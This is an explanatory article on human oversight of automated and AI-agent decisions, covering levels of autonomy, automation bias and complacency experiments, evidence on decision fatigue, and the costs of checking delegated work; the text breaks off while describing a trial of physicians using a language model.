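# Human oversight of automated decisions: summaries, deferral offers and keeping people in the loop

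## What does it mean to keep a person in the loop?

Human oversight of automated decisions, commonly called keeping a "human in the loop", means having people watch, check, correct or overrule what a computer system decides. Engineers and psychologists studied it early on in cockpits and control rooms, and it now matters in hospitals, cars and offices as well. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act require it, as do many company policies. The phrase "human in the loop" covers very different arrangements. It applies to a doctor who reads a scan before looking at the computer's opinion, and many organisations also apply it to a clerk who clicks "approve" four hundred times in an afternoon.

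The phrase "in the loop" is confusing partly because it comes from three separate traditions, which Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) identify in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. In aviation, the human was there to prevent unintended harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the human authorised consequential actions. In machine learning, the human supplied feedback and labels from which the system learned. All three jobs now fall to the ordinary user of an AI agent, an AI system that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as email, files or a browser. The person supervising the work is therefore also the person who wants it done.

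### Delegation and deferral

A person delegates when they pass a decision to a system. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) similarly defines delegation as the transfer of authority to carry out a task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) also requires that responsibility and accountability move with the task, and that the parties have clear roles, boundaries and intentions. This describes delegation done well, but most people who tell an agent to "sort out the Lyon trip" haven't settled any of these things.

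A short instruction of that kind leaves the agent a dozen choices, such as which airport to use, how early to start and what to do if the hotel is full, and the person may have thought about only two of them. *Babysitting AI Agents* notes that agents work from vague, under-specified instructions. This gives them a good deal of discretion over how to carry out the task.

In deferral, the system passes a decision back to a person. It may ask a question or show an approval prompt, which requests permission before the system acts. It may also make a deferral offer, a message that asks who should decide, such as "Shall I choose, or would you like to?"

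A hypothetical AI office assistant has access to its user's mailbox, supplier accounts and travel bookings. On a normal day it makes 200 small decisions: 160 about mail, 25 about invoices and 15 about travel. If its user had reviewed each one, she would have changed four. The assistant archived a note from a former client as advertising. It paid an invoice that still included a delivery charge the supplier had promised to drop. It booked a 6.40 flight to save 30 euros, when she would gladly have paid the difference to leave at nine. It declined a lunch invitation because it clashed with a meeting she would have moved.

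An assistant that gets 98 decisions in 100 right is a good one, and it is working properly. The flight and the lunch are wrong only because of this user's preferences, so no technical check would flag them. A quick look would probably miss them too. If she examines ten of the day's 200 decisions at random, she has about an 81 per cent chance of seeing none of the four bad ones. To be sure of finding them all, she would have to review all 200, which is the work she got the assistant to avoid.

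### Where the loop is

In common usage today, a person is in the loop when they decide or approve each case, and on the loop when they watch the system and can step in. They are out of the loop when they are no longer aware of what it decides or can no longer affect its decisions.

Specialists have never quite agreed on what being in the loop means. The "loop" is probably the engineer's control loop, in which a controller senses a change, responds to it and senses again. In *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018) trace an early use of the term to a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control, in which a computer could direct the planes and leave the human controller out. Their working group of human-factors professionals set out to define the term for driving and found that its members disagreed about what the loop was. Some writers consider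 a driver out of the loop as soon as the hands leave the wheel, others only when the driver stops monitoring the car and the traffic.

Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, use a stricter standard. They count both monitoring and accepting or rejecting a computer's actions as out-of-the-loop performance, because an operator who interacts less with a process may also be less aware of its state. The clerk with four hundred approvals, who is in the loop by current usage, is out of it by this standard. When a seller says a product "keeps a human in the loop", it is worth asking which sense they mean.

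A task can also have more than one loop. Merat and colleagues divide driving into steering and braking from moment to moment, manoeuvres over seconds or minutes, and the choice of route over minutes or hours. A driver can hand over the steering but still choose the route. Similarly, an office user who sets a rule every Monday ("never more than 300 euros for a flight") is in the slow loop but not in the fast one, where the assistant books flights. The assistant could therefore book the 6.40 flight without breaking her rule.

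### Four stages that a system can take over

Early scales of automation ran along a single line from human control to machine control. According to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), the first was Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote operation of undersea equipment. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) split the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different extent, so a system may gather nearly all the information but leave every choice of action to a person.

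The early stages of a decision shape the later ones. Suppose an assistant leaves the choice of flight to its user. It searches two airline booking sites and does not look at trains. It finds 60 flights, drops the more expensive ones, ranks the rest by price and shows her three, with the cheapest at the top labelled "recommended". She picks one and the assistant books it. She formally made the choice, but nothing on her screen showed that there was also a train, which the assistant never looked for, or a nine o'clock flight, which it dropped because of the price.

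*Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, uses Aghion and Tirole's 1997 distinction between formal authority, the official right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls information and initiative. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs between them can acquire real authority even while a manager still signs off on the decision.

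Filtering can still be useful. Few people want to read through 60 flights, and *Behavioural feasible set* draws on Dessein (2002) to argue that delegation is efficient only if the two sides' preferences are close enough. A shorter menu can also improve the human's choice. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) describe systems that propose a set of answers built to contain the correct one with at least a chosen probability. The system proceeds alone if the set contains one answer, and a person chooses if it contains several. On certain tasks, combined accuracy was higher when the person could choose only from that set. However, this guarantee depends on past cases with known correct answers, and such records rarely exist for one person's preferred flight times.

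### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) presents a more recent scheme that starts from the person rather than the four stages of the work. It defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its design lets it operate without user involvement, and it distinguishes five levels by the role that remains for the user. The paper illustrates all five levels with the same request, in which a user wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The model, tools and computer are also the same at every level.

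| User's role | What the agent does with the request | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests searches, summarises reports and completes code as the user works | The plan and every action |
| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then reads and summarises reports while the user analyses data | Can edit the plan, divide up the work and take over at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Plans and does the research, and asks which literature to explore further | Can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take over |
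| 4. Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle, such as a login screen, or needs a sign-off | Can specify beforehand which actions need approval, then approves or refuses |
| 5. Observer | Produces the whole report, including the data analysis | Can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch |

Operators and collaborators are in the loop. An approver is in the loop for actions that trigger a prompt and, at best, on the loop for everything else. An observer can only read the log and switch the system off.

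A user who moves from consultant to approver loses much of their say. In the example from Feng and colleagues, the agent may ask a consultant an open question about what the final report should be like, but it asks an approver to confirm a format it has already picked, a casual document in bullet points. The approver sees other formats only after refusing that one. Feng and colleagues leave open how to keep approvers from "meaningless rubber stamping". They also observe that if an agent at level 4 needs only a simple approval to do something risky, its risks are similar to those of an agent at level 5 that does the same thing without asking.

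An agent's capability does not determine the level it works at. A very capable agent can consult its user before each action, and one that can only call a calculator may run unsupervised. The office assistant could work at any of the five levels on the same underlying model, so somebody chose its level. More user involvement is not always better. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that when the material is too complex for the user to follow, the user's interventions may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided.

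The same role name can describe the AI in one paper and the user in another. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces an older scale by Morris and colleagues (2023) in which "consultant" and "collaborator" describe the AI. An AI consultant takes part only when a human calls on it, whereas an agent whose user is the consultant runs most of the project.

Mitchell and colleagues make the more serious complaint that formal descriptions of the user's role leave out the mental work each role requires. An approver who does the job properly has to judge every request as an expert in the task would, keep track of a plan with many steps, and remember what the agent has already done. Someone with the authority to approve requests may be too tired to do all this.

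### Automation bias, complacency and appropriate reliance

In human-factors research, automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. Sterz and colleagues quote an older definition that calls the output "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

The bias leads to two kinds of error, both measured in experiments. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the system did not report it, as when the office user never hears of the archived client. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong recommendation despite available contrary evidence, as the user would if she approved the invoice while the supplier's promise to drop the charge was in her inbox.

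Complacency means checking an automated system less than its actual failure rate warrants, so someone who seldom checks a system that almost never fails is not complacent. Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. People make both kinds of error, accepting wrong outputs and overruling correct ones.

### Four conditions for meaningful involvement

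None of these labels settles whether a person had any real part in a given decision. The following four conditions are a working test for that, and not an established standard. A person is meaningfully involved in a decision if:

1. they know that the system made a choice;
2. they can understand the choice;
3. they have the time and the authority to change it;
4. they would in fact change it if it were wrong.

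Oversight of the assistant's bad decisions can fail at different points. The user does not know that it archived the client's note. If it had shown her only the invoice's total and the supplier's name before paying, she would have known about the payment but could not have spotted the delivery charge. If the flight confirmation arrives after the deadline for free cancellation, she understands the mistake but can no longer cancel for free. The refused lunch might appear in a daily list where she could reverse the decision, but she doesn't because she has learned to skim the list. The fourth condition does not require her to change decisions often, and she can meet it without changing anything on a day when the assistant makes no bad ones.

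All four conditions have to hold for a bad decision to be corrected, so a small weakness in each can make correction much less likely. Suppose each condition has an 80 per cent chance of holding for a bad decision, given that the earlier ones hold. The chance of a correction is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. On average, the user would correct fewer than two of the assistant's four bad decisions.

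The published account closest to this test is by Sterz and colleagues, who hold that an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference, which rules out "pseudo-options" such as a broken stop button or objections that the workplace routinely ignores. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including which intervention would help. Self-control is the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through. It fails when the work is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, as might happen to someone watching over a fleet of self-driving cars. Fitting intentions means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together suffice for moral responsibility, so whether an overseer can prevent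 harm is closely related to whether they can fairly be blamed for it.

That account is about people who supervise high-risk systems to reduce risk. The working test applies to a single decision, even one as minor as lunch, and compares it with what the person would have wanted. The test lists awareness of the choice separately because that is the first thing a person loses when an agent works quietly in the background.

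The conditions probably affect one another. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and they saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These are feelings, and people may know more or less than they think, but the result suggests that taking away someone's authority can also weaken their sense that they understand what is going on.

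Designers have the least control over the fourth condition, good intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which compares its interface advice with the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set, concedes that a designer may be unable to stop a person with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, though motivating and satisfying work could make good intentions more likely. If Bainbridge was right in 1983 that automation weakens the skills an operator needs to step in, a user who meets all four conditions in her first week with the assistant may not meet them a year later.

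## Does handing decisions to a system relieve people?

People delegate decisions to save effort, which can mean several things. A system might save its user time, lower her mental workload (how demanding the work feels while she does it), or spare her decision fatigue, the supposed decline in the quality of people's decisions after they have made many of them. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can hold without the others. For example, a user could save an hour a day but find the remaining work more demanding.

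### Time saved, with outcomes measured

A fair test of whether a system relieves people has to measure the results as well as the hours, because doing a job worse can also save time. Breast screening in Sweden offers one of the best tests so far. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers randomly assigned women either to this double reading or to reading with the help of an AI system called Transpara, which scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* adds that the software also gave the radiologists decision support.

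*Augmentation or erosion?* reports the first safety analysis, which covered 80,033 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5 per cent in both groups. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises a later analysis, in which the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without it. The radiologists' reading workload was 44 per cent lower with AI, or roughly 1.1 readings per examination instead of 2.

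Finding more cancers does not prove that screening has improved, since some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next scheduled one, are a better guide to what the readers missed. In the final results, the rate of interval cancers was 12 per cent lower in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had designed the trial to test whether AI-supported reading was non-inferior to double reading, meaning not worse by more than a set margin. The interval-cancer result supports non-inferiority, but it is not strong evidence that AI-supported reading misses fewer cancers. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was significantly higher in the AI group, by 6.7 percentage points, while specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups.

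This is strong evidence that a system can take over part of a skilled job without harming the results. However, the 44 per cent is a count of readings and does not measure how long each one took or how the radiologists felt at the end of the day.

The saving also came from choosing to use the software in place of a human reader. In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, Dembrower and colleagues kept both radiologists and added AI as a third reader. An examination with a high enough AI score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This can find more cancers, but it gives the radiologists more to discuss.

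Some cancers get less human attention under the MASAI rule. In Norwegian screening data, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that the older software version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers that screening had detected. The other 12.9 per cent would have had one reader instead of two.

### How heavy the work feels

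The standard way to measure mental workload is to ask people about it. Hart and Staveland published the best-known questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), in 1988. After a task, a person rates it from 0 to 100 on six scales. In the simple version, the researcher averages the six ratings. In the full version, the person also picks, from each of the 15 possible pairs of scales, the one that contributed more to the workload. The number of times they pick a scale becomes its weight.

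Suppose the user of the hypothetical office assistant fills in the questionnaire twice, once after a day of handling mail, invoices and travel herself and once after a day of supervising the assistant. For simplicity, she gives the same weights both times.

| Scale | What she rates | Doing it herself | Supervising | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking it took | 60 | 65 | 5 |
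| Physical demand | How much physical activity it took | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How rushed she felt | 70 | 35 | 1 |
| Performance | How well she did (0 is perfect, 100 is failure) | 30 | 50 | 4 |
| Effort | How hard she had to work | 60 | 45 | 3 |
| Frustration | How irritated or stressed she felt | 40 | 40 | 2 |

Her simple average falls from 45 to 40, so the assistant seems to have lightened her load. But her weighted score rises from 50 to about 52, because she cares most about mental demand and performance, and both got worse. Neither score is wrong, so it makes sense to look at the separate scales before believing a claim that a product "reduces workload".

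Real users report similarly mixed effects. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about AI coding agents. The developers described a lighter workload but demanding supervision. The survey used its own questions rather than the NASA-TLX.

A feeling of relief is also poor evidence of time saved. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which experienced open-source developers believed AI tools had sped them up when they had in fact taken 19 per cent longer. Coding tools have improved a great deal since then, so that figure doesn't show how they affect speed now, but developers may well still overestimate how much time the tools save them.

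Time savings are also hard to measure. In *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate them from records of sessions with a coding agent. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The analysis covered seven of METR's own technical staff, and the researcher had only 34 known task times to check the model's estimates against. METR warns that the method probably overstates the savings, because people tend to do tasks they specialise in and are quicker at them than an average experienced engineer.

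### Do many decisions lead to worse ones?

The idea of decision fatigue grew out of Roy Baumeister's strength model of self-control, which treats self-control as a limited resource that people use up. Psychologists call the result ego depletion. In a typical experiment, one group does a task that requires self-control while another does an easier version, and then both do a second, demanding task. If the model is right, the first group should do worse on the second task.

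Two large replications found almost no effect. Hagger and colleagues (2016) ran the same experiment in 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants, and the average difference was about a twentieth of a standard deviation. Defenders of the theory objected that the first task had not tired people enough. Vohs and colleagues (2021) ran a new test in 36 laboratories with about 3,500 participants, and the effect was about as small. Vohs had earlier published evidence for the theory, which makes the result harder to dismiss. Both studies used short laboratory tasks, so the results could be different for a whole day of real decisions.

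The most famous evidence from real decisions comes from Israeli parole hearings. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) found that judges granted about 65 per cent of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and that the rate returned to about 65 per cent after a food break. They treated the order of cases as effectively random and suggested that tired judges refused requests because it was easier.

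Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied in the same year that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer, who were less likely to get parole, tended to come last before a break. Glöckner (2016) simulated judges who never get tired but plan their time. Granting parole took longer on average than refusing it, so a judge with a few minutes left before a break could fit in a quick refusal but would postpone a case that looked likely to succeed. In the simulation, this alone produced a steep fall in favourable rulings before each break, and Glöckner concluded that the original study had overestimated the effect of fatigue.

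Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) note in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* that later studies of judges have found mixed evidence for decision fatigue. The wider literature also contains many suggestive patterns. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites, as support for decision fatigue, a study in which doctors prescribed more antibiotics as their shifts went on. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes an analysis of 605,835 forecasts by financial analysts, whose accuracy declined as they issued more forecasts in a day. That finding is among the more interesting because it concerns accuracy and not just a shift in what people chose. However, decision fatigue may not explain these patterns, since patients who come in late may differ from those who come early, and analysts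 may leave the harder companies until last.

Andersson and colleagues tried to avoid this problem. They studied specialist nurses on a Swedish medical advice line, who rate on a five-point scale how urgently each caller needs to see someone in person. The researchers explored 203,100 past judgments to find fair comparisons, then fixed their hypotheses and methods before they had access to a new set of 231,076 calls. If tired nurses avoid the effort of gathering information, they should give their own most common rating more often and choose higher urgency ratings to be safe.

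The best comparison came from the early afternoon, when two shifts overlapped and callers reached nurses from either shift roughly at random. Nurses on the morning shift had been working for 6.5 hours on average and had handled about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had been working for just over half an hour and had handled about four. The study also compared nurses' calls before and after breaks in busy periods.

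None of the main tests showed the predicted change. The data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had an effect in the predicted direction. The researchers did find a pattern that looked like decision fatigue in the first set of data when they used time of day as a stand-in for fatigue, as many earlier studies had. They distrusted it because the mix of patients also changes over the day.

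This study is the strongest single piece of evidence on the question, and it counts against a large, general effect. It doesn't rule out a weaker effect or one that appears only in some settings, as Andersson and colleagues acknowledge. The study measured which ratings the nurses gave, not whether they were right. The nurses took about 21 calls in a shift, so the result may not apply to a clerk with four hundred approvals.

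A more modest claim survives, which is that long mental effort makes people feel tired and less willing to continue. *Intensive care physicians' experiences of decision fatigue* describes one current explanation, in which fatigue is a signal that a person's attention might be better spent on something else. If this is right, a tired person can still decide well when the matter seems worth the effort. The office assistant may therefore make its user's evening more pleasant, but there is little reason to expect that sparing her 200 small decisions will improve the large ones.

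### Boredom, hurry and habit

People often blame decision fatigue for lapses caused by boredom, time pressure or habituation. Boredom sets in when too little happens, so it can affect someone who has made hardly any decisions. Time pressure means having too little time for each decision, and it can spoil even the first one of the day. Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated signal. Wu and colleagues cite research showing that people pay less attention to warnings they have seen many times.

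A clerk who clicks "approve" four hundred times in an afternoon could be tired, rushed or used to the prompt, and the remedy depends on which. If she is tired, a rest should help. If she is rushed, a rest will make things worse unless someone also shortens the queue. If she has got used to the prompt, she will probably keep ignoring it after a rest, and showing it less often or changing how it looks might work better. An organisation that blames decision fatigue in every case may offer breaks that don't help.

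### From deciding to supervising

Delegation seldom relieves a person of a decision completely. She still has to explain what she wants, watch for problems and check the result. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026), Hochstein traces this point to cognitive systems engineering, a field that emerged in the early 1980s. The field's central idea is that automation changes the nature of people's work rather than simply reducing it.

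By August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude, were working six hours for every hour employees worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

Hochstein gives the report's estimates of how long a person would take to read one week of agent output in each department: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal, policy and trust, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. The estimates assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute, with no time to think or look anything up. Presumably nobody tries to read it all, so the figures don't measure how much time employees spend on review.

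The time people do spend is harder to measure. Wilmers and colleagues call jobs such as monitoring agents and building tools that make their work visible "meta-work". Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* (2026) reports that meta-work grew from 10 per cent of interactive AI sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026. Hochstein gives 29 per cent for infrastructure teams, the highest of any group, but describes it as a share of time. Converting a share of sessions into a share of the working day would require knowing how long the sessions last and how much work happens outside them. Still, the share of sessions more than doubled, which fits with an April 2026 staff survey in which 20 per cent said their work had moved from doing tasks to "managing Claudes", as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026).

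The agents seem to have made employees more productive. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic produced more code per person, closed more sales per representative and processed more contracts. But the company seems to have turned much of the gain into extra output rather than free time, and Infobae reports that time in meetings rose by 20 per cent in a year. Anthropic is an unusual employer that sells the agents, so other workplaces may see smaller changes, good and bad.

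Supervision can also be tiring in a way that hours worked don't measure. According to Business Today, Anthropic's agents spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. A waiting agent may cost the company very little, and Hochstein notes that the report does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. But the employee faces a queue of requests in no useful order. One engineer compared the agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as for a bleeding finger.

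### When checking costs more than doing

A simple sum shows when delegation saves time. Let *D* be the time a person would need to do the task herself, *I* the time to give instructions, *C* the time to check the result, *p* the chance that the check finds a mistake and *F* the time to fix it. Delegation with checking saves time only if

*I* + *C* + *p* × *F* < *D*.

Suppose a task takes ten minutes to do and two minutes to explain, and one result in five needs a ten-minute repair. If checking takes three minutes, delegating takes an average of 2 + 3 + 0.2 × 10, or seven minutes, which saves three. If checking takes eight minutes, delegating takes twelve, two more than doing the task oneself.

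How long a check takes depends on what the reviewer needs to know. She can see in seconds that a flight is on the right day, but to find out whether there was a better way to travel, she has to repeat the search. Matching an invoice's total to the order is also quick, but discovering that the supplier had promised to drop a charge means going through old messages. Someone who does a task from the start picks up much of this knowledge along the way, whereas a reviewer has to reconstruct it. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which programmers who used the coding assistant Copilot spent about a fifth of their time verifying its suggestions. They also cite one in which developers who found an agent's unfamiliar code hard to review sometimes relied on the fact that it passed its tests. Checking may also get slower over the years if the reviewer loses practice at the task.

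Checking is hardest to justify for small decisions. If the office user needs two minutes on average to make each of the day's 200 decisions and one minute to check each of the assistant's, delegating them all and checking every one saves her 200 minutes, less the time she spends on instructions and repairs. The checking takes 200 minutes and finds four bad decisions, an average of 50 minutes for each. Few people would spend that long to fix a mistake about lunch. If she checks only the 25 invoices, at three minutes each because she has to look up what the supplier promised, she spends 75 minutes and finds one of the four mistakes, the delivery charge.

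## Why do people miss errors in decisions they are asked to check?

People often miss mistakes in decisions they check, even when the evidence is on the same screen and they know that the system sometimes fails. The calculation about the 25 invoices assumed that they would catch every mistake. Psychologists have studied these misses since the early 1990s, at first mostly in flight simulators and later with doctors. Their experiments point to several causes. People can rely on a recommendation instead of looking for evidence, and other work can draw their attention away from the check. Rare errors are hard to spot, and people may feel less responsible for a job they share with a machine. Some misses also result from a sensible decision to check less.

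### One task, with and without an aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with a computer aid to people who did it without one. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, 80 students each completed eight trials of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their plane passed a marker on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone, which happened 100 times in all.

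Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. It was right about 88 events, missed six and was wrong about another six. The students knew that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 on which it was silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
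| 6 on which it was wrong | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce (omission errors), while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. Students with the aid also followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions (commission errors), and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

But the aid improved people's results overall. Those who had it gave about 11 more correct responses where it worked and about six fewer where it failed. The abstract of the 1999 article says that people without the aid outperformed those with it, which is true where the aid failed but not over the whole task.

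The students relied on the aid even though, on average, they underrated it. They thought it announced about 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent. Since they already expected it to miss some events, they would have learned nothing new from a warning that a system "may make mistakes".

### The recommendation replaces the search

A person without an automated aid has to read the gauges to find out whether anything needs doing. When an aid sends her a message first, she already has an answer, and reading the gauges can only confirm or contradict it, so the check is easy to skip. Silence from the aid can have the same effect, because she may take it to mean that all is well.

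People sometimes miss errors even when they look at the evidence. In experiments on commission errors, some people checked only part of the evidence, some saw contrary evidence and discounted it, and others looked straight at it without taking it in. Requiring reviewers to open the invoice before they approve it helps with the first problem but may do little about the other two.

Professional pilots make these errors too. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published a study of airline pilots who flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. All the pilots who received a false alert to shut down an engine did so. In interviews, the same pilots said that they would only reduce the engine's power to idle after such an alert.

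Some pilots also "remembered" cues that had not been there. They described evidence that would normally accompany the problem as if they had seen it before acting. This is a problem for organisations that ask reviewers whether they checked, because a reviewer can honestly report a check that never happened.

### Attention goes to other tasks

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) presented what they called the first evidence that complacency harms performance. Across two experiments, 40 people completed four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation. In the main set-up, they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. They also had to notice any malfunction the routine missed.

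For some people, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine was constantly reliable or unreliable were much worse at noticing its failures than people whose routine alternated. When monitoring was their only task, people noticed failures very well, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

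This last result suggests that the participants could spot the failures but were looking at something else. If so, a reviewer who checks an assistant's work between phone calls may miss errors that she would find easily in a quiet half-hour. The result also shows that monitoring doesn't always fail, although we can't infer much from half-hour sessions about someone who watches a screen all day.

Researchers at first treated complacency and automation bias as separate problems, studying complacency mainly in people who monitor a system and automation bias mainly in people who receive advice from one. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, Parasuraman and Manzey argue that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. They find that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. An omission error can fit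 either description, since the person has failed to look. Automation bias also covers people who look at the evidence and still follow the machine's advice.

Experts' attention shifts in similar ways. In a 2005 study, experienced air traffic controllers used a device that warned them of possible conflicts between aircraft. When the device missed a conflict, fewer controllers noticed it than when they handled the traffic without the device.

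### Errors that almost never happen

The better a system gets, the fewer errors its reviewer sees, and people are worse at finding things that seldom appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did.

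Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that many of these misses were slips of the hand by people who had got used to answering "no". When they let volunteers correct their last answer, the effect largely disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) replied that people still missed many rare targets in harder searches, even when they could correct themselves. An undo button may therefore let reviewers correct some slips, but it can't help a reviewer who never noticed an error.

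When errors are rare, a checker's doubts are also less likely to be justified. Suppose the user of the office assistant has doubts about 90 per cent of its bad decisions and 10 per cent of its good ones. On a day with 200 decisions, four of them bad, she will have about 23 doubts, of which fewer than four are justified. If 50 of the 200 decisions were bad, she would have 60 doubts, of which 45 would be justified. Because most of her doubts are unjustified when the assistant makes few errors, she may learn to ignore them and let through a bad decision that she had doubted.

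A more reliable system can leave fewer errors even if its reviewer catches a smaller share of them. If a system is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 and its reviewer catches 80 per cent of the errors, two get through. If a better system is wrong in one case out of 100 and its reviewer catches only half of the errors, one gets through in every 200 cases. The second reviewer contributes much less to safety, and the low error rate is mostly due to the better system.

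The rarity of errors can't be the only reason people miss them, because in the 1993 experiments people missed failures when the routine's reliability stayed constant, even if it failed often. Most laboratory studies contain far more errors than a good system makes in practice. Skitka's aid failed on 12 events in 100, while the office assistant gets two decisions in 100 wrong. Reviewers at work may therefore miss a larger share of errors than the students did.

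### Responsibility feels shared

People often put in less effort when they work in a group, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka describes an experiment in which people who watched a screen for brief flashes in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people who watched alone. A computer aid might have a similar effect if its user thinks of it as a colleague who is also watching.

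After Skitka's first experiment, the students rated how far the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the map and the gauges. Those who agreed more strongly tended to make more errors. The correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because only 39 students took part in this comparison, and those who had relied on the aid for other reasons might have described it this way afterwards.

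To test whether a second person reduces errors, Skitka had 48 students work alone and 96 work in pairs. The pairs made about as many omission and commission errors as the students who worked alone. Both members of a pair were responsible for watching the instruments, but only the "pilot" pressed the buttons. The "co-pilot" also solved multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

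An organisation should therefore be wary of assuming that a decision signed by two people has been checked twice. But the experiment does not show that two reviewers are always useless. They might do better if each had to record a judgment before learning what the other thought, which is not how the students worked.

### Wrong advice to doctors

In medicine, the person checking the advice usually has years of training in making the decision. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each mammogram came with a rating presented as an AI system's, and the researchers had made 12 of these ratings wrong. The least experienced radiologists correctly rated about 80 per cent of the mammograms when the supplied rating was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For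 the most experienced, the figures were about 82 and 46 per cent.

In a newer trial, *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out to measure automation bias in physicians who use ChatGPT-4o to reach a diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore the model's recommendations. Half of them, chosen at random, received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received versions in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

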